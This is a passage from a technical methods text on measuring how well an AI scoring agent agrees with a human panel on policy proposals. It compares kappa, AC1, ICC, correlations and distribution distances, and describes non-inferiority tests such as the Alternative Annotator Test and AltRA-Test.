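Here sₐ and sₚ are the standard deviations of the agent's and the panel's scores, and r is their correlation. The first term measures the difference in average score, the second the difference in spread, and the third how far the agent's scores fail to rise and fall with the panel's. All of A's mean squared error of 1.0 comes from the first term, and all of B's 0.4 comes from the third. The second term is zero for both agents, but it would be positive for an agent that bunched its scores around 3. One check for bunching is to divide the agent's range by the human range, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) does with estimates of quality inferred from the scores.

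The concordance correlation combines all three in one coefficient:

CCC = 2sₐₚ / (sₐ² + sₚ² + (level error)²),

where sₐₚ is the covariance. It is 0.71 for A and 0.84 for B. These are the same as the quadratic-weighted kappas, and the two formulas always agree when the variances and covariance use n as the divisor.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between proposals. For the absolute agreement of single scorers it is

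ICC = (MSₚ − MSₑ) / (MSₚ + (k − 1)MSₑ + k(MSₛ − MSₑ)/n),

where k is the number of scorers, n is the number of proposals, and the mean squares measure variation between proposals (MSₚ), between scorers (MSₛ) and left over (MSₑ). For A and the panel these are 2.76, 5.00 and 0, so the ICC is 2.76/3.76, or 0.73. For B it is 0.85. Another version, the ICC for consistency, drops the last term of the denominator and with it any penalty for level error. A then gets 1.00 and B 0.84, so the choice of version reverses their order.

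Some versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) describe the mean of several scorers instead of a single scorer, and they give much higher values. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), pairs of nine annotators correlated at 0.967 on average, and the ICC for the mean of all nine was 0.996, which is the value the Spearman–Brown formula gives from 0.967. If an evaluator reports "the ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether it counts differences in harshness as disagreement, or whether it describes one scorer or the mean of several.

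### Order

Pearson's correlation,

r = sₐₚ / (sₐsₚ),

is 1.00 for A and 0.84 for B. Adding a constant to every score, or stretching the scale, leaves it unchanged. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, illustrate the danger with an imaginary judge that is always 0.3 points too harsh. It correlates with people at 0.95 but has a kappa of only 0.45. They tested 54 language models on marking answers as wrong, partly right or right. Of these, 36 correlated with the human average at 0.80 or more, but only 27 of the 36 also matched individual annotators about as closely as the annotators matched one another, or more closely.

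Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks, so any change of scale that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. It is also 1.00 for A and 0.84 for B. Kendall's tau counts pairs of proposals instead. A pair is concordant if the agent and the panel put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. Ten proposals make 45 pairs, and the panel separates 37 of them. B orders 29 of the 37 correctly, reverses 2 and ties 6. The usual version, tau-b, is

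τ_b = (C − D) / √(NₚNₐ),

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, and Nₚ and Nₐ are the numbers of pairs that the panel and the agent separate. B also separates 37 pairs, so its tau is 27/37, or 0.73. A's is 1.00.

Ties complicate all rank measures. Elangovan and colleagues point out that on a five-point scale, at least a fifth of the items must share a rank. An older version of tau divides by all 45 pairs, tied ones included, and would give A only 0.82, although A ranks the items in exactly the panel's order.

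Pairwise accuracy is easier to explain to a council. Among pairs of proposals that the panel scored differently, it is the share that the agent puts in the same order as the panel. A scores 100%. B scores 78% if a tie counts as a mistake and 86% if it counts as half right, so a report has to state the rule. Huang and colleagues used the half-right rule to test whether formulas that fit data better were also more scientifically valid. Fit and validity gave the same order in 53.6% of all pairs, barely above chance, but in 66.4% of pairs with a large gap in fit. Pairs with wide gaps may also be easier for an agent scoring proposals, so an evaluator should report accuracy by the size of the gap between the panel's scores.

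Top-k overlap is the share of the panel's k best proposals that are also among the agent's k best. With k = 2, A gets both and B gets one, because B gave proposal 4 a 5 and proposal 2 only a 4. Mistakes further down the list don't affect the result, and with k this small, a single swap halves it. With k = 5, both agents score perfectly. With k = 3, the measure is undefined unless someone breaks the panel's three-way tie at 4.

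The correlations, kappa, alpha and the ICC all depend on how much the proposals differ. If the council tests B on only the first five proposals, B's MAE is still 0.4, but its correlation and weighted kappa both drop from 0.84 to 0.17. B is as accurate as before, but the panel's scores now differ by only one point, which is no larger than B's mistakes. *Optimizing Reliability of Real-Time Sonographic Examination and Scoring of Joint Synovitis* makes the same point about the ICC in medical scoring. Any agent will look worse on these coefficients when tested on a shortlist of strong proposals than on a mixture of strong and hopeless ones.

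### The use of the scores decides

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Does a constant shift in the agent's scores affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% | 60% | Yes |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.22 | 0.46 | Yes |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distance) | 0.68 | 0.85 | Yes |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.73 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Concordance correlation | 0.71 | 0.84 | Yes |
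| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.84 | No |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.84 | No |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.73 | No |
| Pairwise accuracy (ties count half) | 100% | 86% | No |
| Same approvals at 4 or more | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Top two found | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | No |

If the council approves every proposal that scores 4 or more, B is the better agent. It makes the same decision as the panel on all ten proposals, because none of its four errors moves a score across the threshold. A wrongly rejects proposals 3, 4 and 5. If the council has money for only two proposals, A is better, because it picks the right two even though it scores too harshly.

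The evaluator should choose measures based on the decision that the scores will inform. For approvals, wrong approvals and wrong rejections should be counted separately, since a council may mind one much more than the other. For a funding round, the evaluator should use top-k overlap, with k set by the real budget, and for a published score, MAE together with the level error. Researchers more often choose measures based on the format of the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes a convention of using kappa or the ICC for categories and ordered ratings, and correlations for continuous scores. Under that convention, a judge whose continuous scores are too harsh could still be rated excellent, regardless of the threshold a hospital meant to apply.

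Agent A is also easier to correct than B. Adding one point to each of A's scores would make A perfect on every measure in the table, but adding a constant would not fix B. The council would need to estimate the correction from proposals outside the test, and the correction would work only if A's scores were too low by the same amount on every subject.

### When people approve nearly everything

Chance correction becomes contentious when one answer dominates, as it often does in recorded votes. Suppose people approve 90 of 100 proposals. Agent C approves all 100. Agent D approves 90, but it rejects 5 that people approved and approves 5 that they rejected. Both agents agree with people 90% of the time.

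For C, the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so kappa is 0. For D, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If people had approved 50 of the 100 and an agent had made the same 5 mistakes each way, expected agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

| | People approve | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Rejections found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
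| Agent C, always approves | 90 of 100 | 90% | 0 | 0.89 | 0 of 10 |
| Agent D, 5 errors each way | 90 of 100 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 5 of 10 |
| Same errors, even split | 50 of 100 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 45 of 50 |

Critics call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs regularly. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, but their kappa was 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of exactly 0 in subsets of its data where one annotator always chose the dominant answer.

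Kappa must be 0 in that last case because observed and expected agreement are equal whenever one scorer never varies, whatever the other scorer does. Zero is also the right value for measuring whether a scorer can tell proposals apart, since a scorer who always says yes gives no information about which proposals deserve it. D's 0.44 is defensible on the same grounds, because D found only half of the rejections, while the agent at even prevalence found 45 of 50.

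The better objection to kappa is that it depends on the set of proposals as well as on the scorer. If a council compares an agent's kappa on routine planning applications with its kappa on contested budget items, the difference may reflect approval rates rather than how well the agent scores. Kappa can also mislead when almost all the true answers are the same and careful scorers notice this.

### The dispute over AC1

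The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another coefficient, AC1, which AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* describes as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa. For yes-or-no scores it has kappa's form with a different chance term:

AC1 = (Pₒ − γ) / (1 − γ),  γ = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average of the two scorers' approval rates. The reasoning behind γ is that scorers are sure about most items and toss a coin on the rest, so chance agreement can arise only on the items where at least one of them guesses. Gwet estimated how common guessing is from how evenly the answers divide, because a lopsided split suggests little of it. With K categories, γ becomes the sum of πₖ(1 − πₖ) divided by K − 1, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that it can never exceed 0.5.

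The main experimental support comes from *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), in which more than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could work out how much agreement came from guessing. They arranged the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings each. True reliability averaged 0.56, while AC1 averaged 0.60 and kappa 0.24. When 99% of the bars belonged to one category, kappa averaged 0.04, although true reliability was still 0.56. Plain percentage agreement was too high by 0.13 on average but tracked the differences between sessions best of all, explaining 84% of the variation in true reliability, against 72% for AC1 and 31% for kappa.

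Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that γ is the rate at which two independent scorers would disagree. As a result, for a given level of agreement, AC1 rises as the split between approvals and rejections becomes more uneven, even though an uneven split makes chance agreement more likely. Kappa falls in the same situation. In one of their examples, two scorers each approve 90% of the items and never reject the same one. Their agreement is 80%, the lowest possible at those approval rates, and kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

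AC1 has the same weakness with agents C and D. It is slightly higher for C, which approves everything, than for D, which found half of the rejections. The experiment with bars doesn't rule out this problem, because its raters were trying to judge each item and usually had a reason when they agreed on the common answer, whereas C approves every proposal regardless of its content. Agents may well learn to give the most common answer, so kappa is safer for testing them, even though it can be too severe.

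The choice of coefficient can decide whether agreement seems to be rising. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) studied four systems that looked for debt covenants in company filings. Changing which documents were counted raised kappa for all six pairs of systems and lowered AC1 for all six, because their corrections for chance agreement moved in opposite directions. The paper also stresses that none of the coefficients here can distinguish scorers who share an error from scorers who are all right.

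Experts have not settled the matter. In the survey behind the *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies*, a checklist for medical measurement, only 56% agreed that kappa was the preferred measure for yes-or-no scores. Panellists advised reporting how often each scorer used each answer, along with specific agreement, which is calculated separately for approvals and rejections. For rejections it is

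2 × (both reject) / (rejections by the agent + rejections by people),

which is 0% for C and 50% for D. For approvals it is 95% and 94%. These four percentages describe the two agents better than any single coefficient. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, add that researchers should choose their main coefficient before seeing the results, since the coefficients answer different questions and one of them will usually look better.

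### Labels such as "substantial"

Researchers often describe kappa values in words using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out.

On that scale, agent A's agreement with the panel is "poor" by Cohen's kappa and "substantial" by quadratic-weighted kappa. Agent B's is "moderate" by the first measure and "almost perfect" by the second. Agent D's is "moderate" by Cohen's kappa and would be "almost perfect" if the labels were applied to AC1. Many researchers do apply them to AC1, but Vach and Gerke say they shouldn't, because AC1 usually gives higher values than kappa for the same ratings.

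Even when only one coefficient is used, a verbal label such as "moderate" doesn't account for the difficulty of the task. A kappa of 0.55 between an agent and a person would be excellent on proposals where two council members reach 0.50 with each other, but worrying where they reach 0.85. A statistical test can address how far below human–human agreement an agent may fall and how to show that the result isn't due to chance.

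### Proposals that split the panel

All the measures so far compare the agent with one reference score per proposal, which is misleading when the panel divides into camps. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in predicting human disagreement. In one task, four annotators rated, on a scale from −5 to 5, whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" meant the same thing. Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. The mean is 1.25, which is more than two points from every rating.

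The alternative is to compare the whole distribution of the panel's scores with a distribution from the agent. Let pᵢ be the share of the panel that gives score i, and qᵢ the share of the agent's answers. Total variation distance adds up the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no score in common. The Manhattan distance is the same sum without the half. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = ½(p + q):

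JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

It also runs from 0 to 1. Neither measure takes account of the order of the scores, so an answer of 2 is as far from 1 as an answer of 5 is. Wasserstein distance does take account of it. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. On a scale with steps of one point it is

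W = Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|,

where Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the shares of scores at or below i.

Suppose that half the panel gives a proposal 1 and half gives it 5.

| Agent's answers over many runs | Error of the mean | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half 2, half 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half 1, half 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents are perfect if judged by the mean. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence identify the agent that reproduces the split, but only Wasserstein distance shows that the second agent is closer than the first. Leonardelli and colleagues therefore used Wasserstein distance for ordered ratings and Manhattan distance for categories.

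They dropped cross-entropy, which earlier rounds of the competition had used, because of its counterintuitive properties. The closely related Kullback–Leibler divergence averages log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the panel's scores, so it has the drawback of being infinite whenever a panel member gives a score that the agent never gives. It also changes if the two distributions swap places. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models as judges of toxic comments. The divergence favoured Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one direction and Mistral Small in the other, although Mistral Small's decisions to allow or suppress comments matched people's far less well than Claude's did, under the simplest assumption about what the raters meant.

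That assumption mattered because the raters had to pick a single answer, and one option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". If four in ten raters who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic", Mistral Small becomes the better judge. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. A council that did the same could distinguish a panel member who is sure of a 2 from one who finds any score from 2 to 4 reasonable.

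The evaluator has to compare distributions proposal by proposal. Across all ten proposals in the first example, agent B used each score as often as the panel did, so the distance between the two overall distributions is zero despite B's four mistakes. Shuffling B's scores among the proposals would leave the distance at zero.

Like a coefficient, a distance needs a human baseline. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), models and people labelled speeches for solidarity with migrants. With detailed labels, the total variation distance between a group of models and the people was 0.49, only slightly more than the 0.45 between two halves of the human group. With broad labels, both distances fell, to 0.32 and 0.19, but the distance between the human halves fell further, so the models did worse relative to the human baseline.

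Getting a distribution of scores from an agent is difficult. Rerunning the agent only measures how much its answers vary, and a consistent agent will answer 3 every time even if it could have described both sides of a divided panel. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared distributions of emotion labels for short texts. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's labels was between 0.45 and 0.59 for four general-purpose language models, and 0.30 for a classifier trained for the task. The evaluator can instead ask the agent to estimate what share of the panel will give each score, or to predict each member's score. Leonardelli and colleagues assessed predictions of individual scores separately, using the average absolute error as a share of the scale. Predicting individual scores is a stricter test, because an agent can get the shares right while assigning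 scores to the wrong people.

Averaging a panel's scores suits a council that wants one score per proposal. But the mean discards the information a council needs to tell whether its value set is ambiguous, how many residents will object, or whether a majority would pass the proposal. For example, if 60% of a panel scores a proposal 4 and 40% scores it 1, the mean is 2.8, which is below an approval threshold of 3 even though most members approve.

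Most data sets have such splits. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three sets of ratings of software. In one of them, six people rated how well short notes described and explained changes to a program, on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings differed by two points or more on almost half of the notes. Alpha was 0.24 to 0.40 on those notes, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on notes where the ratings differed by one point. For researchers who need a single number, He and colleagues propose one that compares the judge with individual raters, sets random scoring at 0 and human agreement at 1, and gives more weight to items on which people agree.

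Reporting contested items separately can mislead if the same ratings are used both to identify those items and to measure human agreement on them. Human agreement will look poor, and any scorer from outside the panel will look better by comparison. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place, the human also appeared to beat the panel on contested code summaries. With six or more raters, an evaluator can avoid this problem by using half of them to identify the contested proposals and the other half to measure agreement.

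## Testing whether the agent does as well as a human scorer

A council might want an agent to replace one person on a panel of three or more scorers. It would then need to test whether the agent agrees with the rest of the panel about as well as that person does. The test needs a numerical definition of "about as well", and it must compare the agent and the person with the same reference, or it will favour one of them.

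### The same reference for the agent and the person

Suppose three people score a set of proposals, the scores of any two of them correlate at 0.49, and the agent's scores contain the same amount of error as one person's. A fair comparison should find that the agent does as well as a person, but two of the three comparisons below do not.

| What the evaluator compares | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
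| Agent with the mean of all three people, people with one another | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Agent and person with the mean of all three people | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Agent and person with the mean of the other two people | 0.57 | 0.57 |

A fair test leaves one person out, compares both that person and the agent with the remaining people, and repeats this for each member of the panel. Comparing the agent with single people, and people with each other, is also fair because the reference is equally noisy for both. Comparing the agent with the panel's mean but people with each other favors the agent, as it did in the research on essay marking. Comparing everyone with the mean of all three people favors the person, because that mean includes the person's own errors.

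*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in real data. Three people and five language models judged whether answers written in Indian languages did what the task required. Two people's scores correlated at 0.474 on average, and a model's scores correlated with a person's at 0.418. Against the mean of all three people, the models' correlation rose to 0.519, which seemed to put them above human level. The researchers then compared one person and the models with the mean of the other two people. The results, reported as angles, correspond to correlations of about 0.49 for the models and 0.55 for the person, so the models were behind again.

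### A margin fixed in advance

An ordinary significance test can't show that an agent is as good as a person. It assumes that the two are equal, so a small test will often find no significant difference even when the agent is clearly worse. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the agent is worse by at least some margin, which the evaluator fixes in advance. The agent passes only if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall relative to the person lies below that margin.

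For example, suppose people agree with the rest of the panel at 0.70 and the agent at 0.66. The difference is −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.03. The interval includes zero, so the evaluator can't conclude that the agent is worse than a person. But its lower end is −0.11, so the agent clearly fails the test at a margin of 0.05 and narrowly fails at 0.10.

The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of proposals, so four times as many proposals would halve it. If the difference stayed the same, the interval would run from about −0.075 to −0.005. It would exclude zero, which would show that the agent is worse than a person. It would also exclude a loss of 0.10, which would show that the agent is non-inferior at that margin. The agent can be both worse and non-inferior because the loss is smaller than the 0.10 the council said beforehand it would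 accept.

At a margin of 0.05, the agent still fails. Its measured difference is −0.04, so it could pass only if the interval extended less than 0.01 below that estimate, which would take about 49 times as many proposals as the original test. An agent that truly matched people would pass at this margin about 29% of the time in the original test and 80% of the time with four times as many proposals. A council that wants a strict margin therefore needs a large test, or it will reject good agents.

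The evaluator should base the margin on how much harm wrong scores would do, and has to choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise, an evaluator who had seen the first interval could pass the agent by choosing a margin of 0.12.

### Why to resample proposals

Evaluators usually estimate such an interval with a bootstrap. A program draws proposals at random from the test, with replacement, until it has as many as the test contains. It keeps all the scores that people and the agent gave each drawn proposal, recalculates both agreement figures, and records the difference. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of these differences forms the interval.

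Drawing single ratings instead of whole proposals would make the interval too narrow. If a proposal is badly worded, the agent may disagree with all five of its human scorers for the same reason, so the five disagreements carry little more information than one. Suppose five people each score 100 proposals, and the agent's errors against different people on the same proposal correlate at 0.4. The variance of the average is then 1 + 4 × 0.4, or 2.6, times what it would be for 500 independent comparisons. The 500 comparisons are therefore equivalent to only about 192 independent ones, and getting above 250 would require more proposals, however many people scored each one.

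Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *STATe-of-Thoughts* when they tested a method for generating persuasive arguments. A language model judged 5,000 random pairs drawn from 354 arguments, so the same argument appeared in many comparisons. Arguments from the new method beat randomly chosen ones 78.7% of the time. Resampling whole arguments gave an interval of 73.9% to 83.2%. Treating the 2,500 or so comparisons between the two groups as independent would have given a narrower interval, roughly 77% to 80%. For the same reason, an evaluator of policy scores should resample closely related proposals, such as the clauses of one bill, as a group.

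### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out comparison into a formal procedure. They recommend at least three people and say that 50 to 100 items are enough in most cases. For policy scores, the steps are:

1. Leave out one person. On each proposal, measure how far that person and the agent each are from the remaining people. For numerical scores, the distance is the square root of the average squared gap.
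2. Give the agent a win if it is at least as close as the person, and give the person a win if they are at least as close as the agent. A tie counts as a win for both. The agent's share of wins is its *advantage probability* over that person, ρₐ, and the person's share is ρₕ.
3. Test whether ρₐ is greater than ρₕ − ε. The *cost-benefit allowance* ε is a concession to the agent for being cheaper and faster than a person.
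4. Do the same for every other person, then adjust for the number of tests. The adjustment controls the false discovery rate, so that on average at most 5% of the people the agent seems to beat are false victories.
5. Calculate the *winning rate*, which is the share of people the agent still beats. The agent passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose that the remaining people gave a proposal 4 and 5, the person left out gave it 3, and the agent gave it 4. The person's distance is 1.58 and the agent's is 0.71, so the agent wins. Over 100 proposals, the agent might be closer on 25 and the person on 30, with ties on the other 45. The advantage probabilities are then 0.70 for the agent and 0.75 for the person. The third step uses a paired t-test,

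t = (ρₕ − ρₐ − ε) / (s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the difference in wins across the n proposals. With an allowance of 0.2, t is −2.0 and the p-value is 0.023. With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value is 0.25 and the agent doesn't beat this person.

The adjustment in the fourth step depends on all the p-values together. With three people, the agent beats all of them if every p-value is below 0.027, so three p-values of 0.023 would give a winning rate of 1. If two were 0.023 and the third were above 0.027, the cutoff would drop to 0.018 and the agent would beat nobody.

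Whether an agent passes depends very much on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are trained annotators and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers, partly because replacing an expert saves more money. When they varied the allowance for four language models on ten datasets, the models nearly always passed with an allowance above 0.3 and nearly always failed with one below 0.05. A council that pays for experts because mistakes would be serious should hesitate to give the agent the largest recommended allowance. The researchers accept any value with a reasonable justification, and they list the consequences of mistakes among the things to consider.

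With the recommended allowances, at least one of the six models in the main experiments passed on nine of the ten datasets under some form of prompting. Results also varied within datasets: on pictures of skin lesions, the models all passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An agent might similarly pass on household cost and fail on liberty, so a council should test each criterion separately. The adjustment for false discoveries must then cover all the tests.

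Counting ties as wins can make an agent look better than it is when most human scores are the same. In one dataset, people rated how consistent summaries were with their sources, and 89% of their scores were 5. A small Mistral model also gave mostly 5s, and its advantage probability was 0.87, against about 0.45 for the other models. Yet across all the qualities rated in that dataset, its scores correlated with people's at only 0.12. It passed for much the same reason that an agent that approves everything can have high percentage agreement. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight in such cases.

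The test also has a version for a single trusted expert, which would suit a value set with one author. The evaluator recruits other people to score the same proposals and checks whether the agent's scores or theirs are closer to the author's. The choice of people is critical, because an agent can look good simply by beating careless scorers.

### Many people with few ratings each

The test compares the agent with each person separately, so it needs many scores from every person. Calderon and colleagues advise at least 30 each. Bamberger and colleagues used a very different design, in which 288 paid participants each judged ten pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics, out of a pool of 50 pairs, and chose the more persuasive argument in each. The researchers compared these choices with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

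The study collected nearly 2,900 human judgements, or about 58 for each pair, but each of the 288 tests used only ten. Even if the model had beaten every participant, the adjustment for false discoveries would have required a p-value of about 0.008 or less from each test's ten judgements. The researchers called the winning rate uninformative for their study and instead reported the average advantage probability, which was 0.841.

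The model's advantage probability of 0.841 is less impressive than it looks because it counts ties as wins. Two participants chose the same argument 56% of the time. A participant in the model's place would therefore tie with the person left out in 56% of cases and win about half of the rest, for an advantage probability of about 0.78. The model beat that by about 0.06, a much smaller lead than comparing 0.841 with 0.5 would suggest.

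### AltRA-Test

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed a test for data like these, where different people score different items. It never uses the identity of the scorers. In each round of a bootstrap, a program draws proposals with replacement and then draws three human scores for each. It calculates the agreement among the three, Rₕ, normally with Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three scores on each proposal with the agent's and calculates the agreement again, Rₘ. The agent passes if

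Rₘ − Rₕ + ε > 0

in more than 95% of the rounds. The margin ε is 0.1 × (1 − Rₕ), so the agent may increase the panel's disagreement by at most a tenth. For larger panels the margin is smaller, because one replaced score has less effect.

In the earlier example, where people agreed at 0.70, this margin would be 0.03. Replacing one of three people with the agent changes two of the three pairs of scorers, so if the agent agrees with each remaining person at 0.66, the panel's agreement falls by about two thirds of 0.04, or 0.027. This loss is within the margin, but so close to it that only a very large test could show this.

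To check AltRA-Test, Omar and colleagues simulated items with known right answers and varied how often the simulated people and the simulated agent got them wrong. Agents that were more accurate than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Less accurate agents passed less than 5% of the time at all three sizes. The researchers also ran the Alternative Annotator Test and the Statistical Turing Test on the same data. At any given rate of wrongly passing worse agents, AltRA-Test passed more of the better ones than either of the other tests did. The researchers think this is because it pools everyone's scores instead of splitting them by person. Its results barely changed when each simulated person scored only one item.

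They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 if each model used its best style of prompt. Results depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness. One dataset of photographs also had official right answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

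The researchers conclude that about 100 items are often enough. Among models that passed with 300 items, the median number needed to pass was 111. But this median excludes every model that failed with 300, and some of those may have been good enough but too close to the margin for a test of that size to show it. A council should treat 100 proposals as a starting point if it expects the agent to match or outperform people, and plan for many more if it expects the agent to do slightly worse.

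Because the margin grows as human agreement falls, the test is too easy to pass when the people on the panel agree very little. An agent that scores at random has an agreement of about zero with everyone, so it lowers the panel's agreement by two thirds of Rₕ, which is less than the margin whenever Rₕ is below about 0.13. In the simulations, random agents began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. The participants who judged arguments about plastics had an alpha of 0.118, so their agreement was too low for the test, although the layout of that study would have suited it.

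An agent can also pass the test with the whole panel but fail with one group in it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when raters were drawn from all groups together. When the researchers required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. If renters and homeowners read "ordinary households" differently, a council could run the test separately for each group, provided that at least three people from that group scored every proposal.

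### Using the spread among people as the margin

Han and colleagues' screen of 54 models, *Judge's Verdict*, sets its margin by how much people differ from one another. Three experts and each model marked the same 1,994 answers. For each of the 36 models that passed the first step, a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' mean, Han and colleagues averaged the model's kappa with each expert and calculated

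z = (κ_model − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between the three pairs of experts. The reference is a single person on both sides, so this comparison is fair.

Two experts had an average kappa of 0.801. Of the 36 models, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human average, which the researchers call "human-like". Four were more than one standard deviation above it, which they call "super-consistent", and nine were more than one below it. The number of models that pass depends on the cutoff. At one standard deviation 27 passed, but 18 would have passed at half a standard deviation and 33 at 1.96.

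The screen was strict because the experts agreed so closely. GPT-4.5 had a kappa of 0.806 and a model from the Qwen family had 0.780, a gap of only 0.026 but nearly one standard deviation. With one erratic expert on the panel, the standard deviation would have been larger, and weaker models would have passed. The standard deviation also comes from only three numbers. It describes how pairs of people differ, not how precisely the test measured the model, so marking more answers would not shrink it. A council could use the screen to discard poor agents with little effort, but it would still need a margin and a confidence interval to support a claim of non-inferiority.

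### Why agreement among models is not enough

All these tests need people, who are slow and expensive. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether scores from several models can be trusted without people if the models agree. They used 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, scored every answer on whether it met the demands of the task, whether its language was acceptable and whether it contained made-up claims. The researchers treat only the first of these as having a checkable answer. The table gives the average correlation between two scorers of each kind.

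| Quality scored | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the demands of the task | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Made-up claims | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

A model agreed with a person only 58% as closely as another person did on language, 66% as closely on made-up claims, and 88% as closely on the demands of the task. The models' agreement with one another didn't reveal these gaps, because by that measure they had reached the human level on all three qualities. The models seem to share a standard for good language that differs from people's, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text. Interpreting a value set written in prose is probably closer to judging language than to checking a task's requirements, but the study included only one checkable quality, so we can't tell from it where the boundary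 lies.

The gap was wider on a second set of answers, about community health, where the scorers chose the better of two replies. Models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.445 and with people at 0.128. That dataset merges the judgements of 15 people into one, so agreement between people can't be calculated from it. Some of the gap may come from noise in the human choices.

Averaging more models helps only up to a point, because it removes the errors specific to each model but keeps the ones they share. On acceptable language, one model's scores correlated with the mean of two people's scores at about 0.25, compared with 0.38 for the average of all five models and 0.43 for the person left out. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that adding more similar models would raise the correlation to about 0.40 at most. On made-up claims, the estimated limit is 0.43, compared with 0.44 for the person.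 On the demands of the task, the average of just two models had a higher correlation than the person. These comparisons favour the models, because they compare an average of several models with one person.

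## Checking that the value set determines the score

An agent can match a panel's scores closely without using the value set, because many proposals are popular or unpopular under any values. Suppose a panel scores ten proposals from 0 to 10, once under a value set that prioritizes economic growth and once under one that prioritizes the environment. Four proposals, such as repairing leaking water mains, get a 9 both times, and four others, such as building a gold statue of the mayor, get a 2 both times. Only the remaining two are informative proposals, meaning that their scores depend on the value set. The panel gives them 9 and 2 under the growth value set, and 3 and 8 under the environmental one. An agent that never reads the value set could match the panel on the other eight and always give these two 6 and 5. Its scores would correlate with the panel's at 0.92 under both value sets.

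Restricting the test to informative proposals would expose this agent. So would running it again with the value set removed or changed.

### Control conditions

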